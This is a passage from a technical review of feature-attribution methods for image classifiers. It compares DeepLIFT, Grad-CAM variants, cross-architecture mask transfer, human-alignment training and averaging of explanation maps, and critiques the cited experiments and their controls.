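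In another experiment, only 10 of 20 features had any effect, and the task was to identify them from the size of their scores. The raw gradient was almost perfect for linear effects, while DeepLIFT with a single average reference did worse. DeepLIFT gives a feature close to its average a contribution near zero, even if the output depends on it heavily. DeepSHAP, which uses several references, was much more reliable. Explaining what made one case different may therefore require a different method from finding which features matter in general.

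This is good evidence that faithful methods can produce conflicting rankings, but it covers a simple situation, with purely additive effects and uncorrelated features. If features interact, changing the reference can shift a contribution by a different amount in each case. Koenen and Wright also did not test images or Grad-CAM, where the choice of layer and the averaging of gradients also cause disagreement.

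One can separate these causes for DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM by first comparing their maps at the layer that feeds a ResNet's pooling, with zeros as DeepLIFT's reference. The maps must match there, apart from the effect of Grad-CAM's ReLU. If they don't, the software is probably not doing what the user thinks. If they match there but differ in ordinary use, the two methods are measuring different things about the network.

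### Rankings of networks also depend on the method

Researchers sometimes use maps to compare networks, for example to find one whose explanations stay stable during training. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that such a claim, when based on a single method, is valid only if it names the method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with most layers frozen and then with layers unfrozen for fine-tuning. They compared the maps from the two stages for 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages.

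They used Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses a separate gradient at each position. Overlap in the table compares the regions where the rescaled maps exceed 0.2, and correlation compares all the scores:

| Method | Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
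| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, the most stable network was InceptionV3 with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks changed places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

The choice of measure mattered more than the method. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap and the highest correlation with both methods. This may be partly because overlap depends on how much of the image the regions cover. Two unrelated regions that each cover 87% of an image would have an overlap of about 0.77, almost the same as InceptionV3's best score.

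Stability is also a doubtful goal here, because fine-tuning changes the network. A method that always produced the same map would score 1, but a faithful map should change if the network starts using different evidence.

### Passing masks between architectures

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) tested whether the image regions that matter to one network are also useful to another in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*. They computed attribution maps for one network, multiplied each image by its map to darken low-scoring pixels, and gave the resulting images to other networks. The networks were three sizes of EfficientNet (B5, B6 and B7) and a vision transformer (ViT).

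They used Grad-CAM and a version of Soundness Saliency, a method that searches for a mask that preserves the network's prediction when pixels from other images fill the rest. They did not test DeepLIFT. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Maps from | Tested on | Whole image | Grad-CAM mask | Soundness Saliency mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B7 | B7 | 78.47 | 58.87 | 74.09 |
| B7 | B6 | 75.90 | 55.74 | 73.61 |
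| B7 | B5 | 77.27 | 57.24 | 73.76 |
| ViT | ViT | 89.92 | 58.56 | 88.83 |
| ViT | B6 | 75.90 | 44.21 | 71.90 |
| ViT | B5 | 77.27 | 43.47 | 73.10 |

All three EfficientNets lost about 20 percentage points with B7's Grad-CAM masks. Kadir and colleagues take the similar losses as a sign that different architectures detect the same features. They suggest that Grad-CAM's larger losses mean its maps miss important information.

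The networks' accuracy could also fall by similar amounts because they all learned from ordinary photographs and masked images are unfamiliar to them. Darkening every pixel equally might have the same effect without selecting any features. A mask that kept the whole image would not lower any network's accuracy, so the networks would seem to agree perfectly. The apparent agreement therefore depends on how much of the image a mask keeps, and Soundness Saliency may have done better partly because it kept more.

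A useful control would mask each photograph with the map from a different photograph, keeping the masks' typical shapes and brightness but putting them in the wrong places. If accuracy again fell by about 20 points, the original result would provide little evidence about shared features. If it fell much further, the location of the highlights must have mattered. Kadir and colleagues did not run this control or one with random masks.

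The accuracies also don't show whether the networks failed on the same images, since two networks could each lose 20 points on entirely different ones. The losses look less uniform as proportions of each network's original accuracy. With ViT's Grad-CAM masks, ViT kept 65%, B6 kept 58% and B5 kept 56%.

Soundness Saliency's results are more encouraging. Masks optimised for one network worked almost as well on others, so they probably did not depend entirely on quirks of the original network. The masked images still contained useful evidence, but another network could use that evidence even if the original had relied on something else. The experiment did not change any maps to make them agree, or test whether maps that transfer better are more faithful.

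### Networks can agree on labels and differ in their reasons

Faithful maps should sometimes disagree across networks. Consider two classifiers that assign a positive label whenever their output is above zero:

h₁ = 5 + x and h₂ = 5 − x

Both models assign the same label for any x between −4 and 4. But increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so their gradients have opposite signs. With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT's contributions are also opposite, x for the first model and −x for the second. Forcing the two explanations to match would make at least one of them wrong.

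Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove a general version. For any binary classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that assigns the same labels everywhere and has the gradients of the unrelated function, except very close to the boundary between the labels. The proof builds it by adding a constant to the unrelated function where the label is positive and subtracting one where it is negative, which doesn't change the gradient on either side of the boundary.

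Feature attributions also differed widely in practice. On a dataset of German credit applications, networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training example had similar accuracy but shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. Combining several networks into an ensemble roughly doubled the agreement on the main measures.

Such an ensemble is a new model, and if it averages the networks' logits, its gradient is exactly the average of their gradients. The averaged map is then faithful to the ensemble's sensitivity, but it may describe any single network in it poorly. Saporta and colleagues also used ensembles, of 30 networks each, and the ensembles' maps overlapped better with the radiologists' outlines than the best single network's maps did on all ten findings. That is a gain in plausibility, and neither result shows that a method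 became more faithful to a given network.

### Training networks to match people

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, changed networks to make them agree with people. Their human maps came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which players select the parts of a photograph that help a partner recognise the object. They compared these maps with the input gradients of 84 networks and divided each rank correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

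The best match, a DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. The match got worse among the more accurate networks. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but scored only 22%. Half of the 84 networks scored no higher than the average of all the human maps, which is brightest near the centre and is the same for every photograph.

The human maps are smooth and the gradients are speckled, so a low correlation may partly reflect gradient noise. Players in ClickMe worked with a network, VGG16, and may have learned to select whatever it could recognise, so their maps may not reflect human vision alone. Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller set of maps from a game between two people, and found the same trade-off between accuracy and agreement.

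They then trained four networks with an extra penalty, which they call the neural harmonizer. If g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map, the loss is

classification loss + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several scales, z gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above zero. The penalty therefore compares where the strongest scores are, at coarse and fine scales, and ignores their overall size. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θⱼ. The harmonised networks were more accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks, and their maps were closer to the human maps.

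The raw gradient correctly measures sensitivity in both versions, so the training did not make it a more faithful explanation. A human-looking gradient also does not prove that the network now recognises objects as people do. Black and colleagues' theorem shows that a classifier's gradients can change almost completely while the labels it assigns stay the same.

Fel and colleagues also compared behaviour, which is a better test. They showed 199 people photographs of animals and other objects with only some of the important pixels visible, and gave them just over half a second to decide whether they saw an animal. The same images can be used to measure how much of those features a network needs. They reported that harmonised networks came closer to people than any other network they tested, both in where the important features were and in how the networks used them. This suggests a real change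 in the networks, but they did not test whether DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM explained the harmonised networks more faithfully.

### Averaging different methods

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, combine attribution maps from several methods without changing the network. They rescale each map so that its scores add up to 1, then average the maps at every pixel. A second version divides this average by the standard deviation across methods plus a small constant, which gives less weight to pixels on which the methods disagree.

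Their argument for averaging assumes that a true map exists. If error means squared distance from that map, then

average error of the methods = error of the averaged map + spread of the methods around their average

The spread cannot be negative, so the averaged map's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of the methods, though it can be larger than the best method's. Suppose the true score of a pixel is 1 and two methods give 1 and 3. Their squared errors are 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. The average score is 2, with a squared error of 1, which is lower than the mean but higher than the first method's error. If both methods give 3, they agree perfectly, and averaging leaves the squared error at 4.

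In the experiment with the network that could not use the bottom of the image, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all gave credit to the hidden strip, a shared error of this kind. Averaging their maps could not remove this credit, because none of the maps had negative scores to cancel it. HiResCAM gave the strip no credit, and averaging its map with the others would have made that map less accurate.

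The assumption of a single true map is also questionable when the methods measure different things. An average of a sensitivity map and a contribution map may measure neither sensitivity nor contribution. Including DeepLIFT in such an average would also mean rescaling its scores to add up to 1, after which they would no longer show how much of the change in the logit came from each pixel.

Rieger and Hansen tested their averages by removing image segments in order of importance and measuring how quickly the network's output fell. Higher scores are better. The averages combined the raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, but not DeepLIFT:

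| Network | Grad-CAM | Best single method | Plain average | Average divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 78.5 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 73.5 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The second version beat the best single method on every network, by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. This is direct evidence that it is more faithful to the output, and the other forms of harmonisation lack such evidence. However, the test can miss some faults. Guided Backpropagation was the best single method on ResNet50, although its maps hardly change when the later layers are random. Because the test removes whole segments, it may give a high score to any map that covers the object, which an average of smooth and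 speckled maps is likely to do. The scores also don't measure internal faithfulness.

Blurring can also bring maps together. On VGG19, blurring Integrated Gradients made it succeed and fail on much the same images as Grad-CAM, without adding information from another method. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) replaces the equal weights in the average with weights chosen to improve a particular property. The version optimised for robustness had the best robustness scores of all the methods and averages it was compared with. This was the aim of the optimisation, so it is weak evidence of improvement in any other respect.

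*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that different methods give similar attributions, and lets the user control how much disagreement to allow. In principle, this could make the methods more faithful. On a linear model, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give the same correct contributions if they use zeros as the reference, so training could increase agreement by making the network closer to linear. But the network could also learn a function on which the methods make the same mistake. Distinguishing these cases would require testing the maps against the retrained network, for example by resetting hidden units and comparing the effects with the units' scores.
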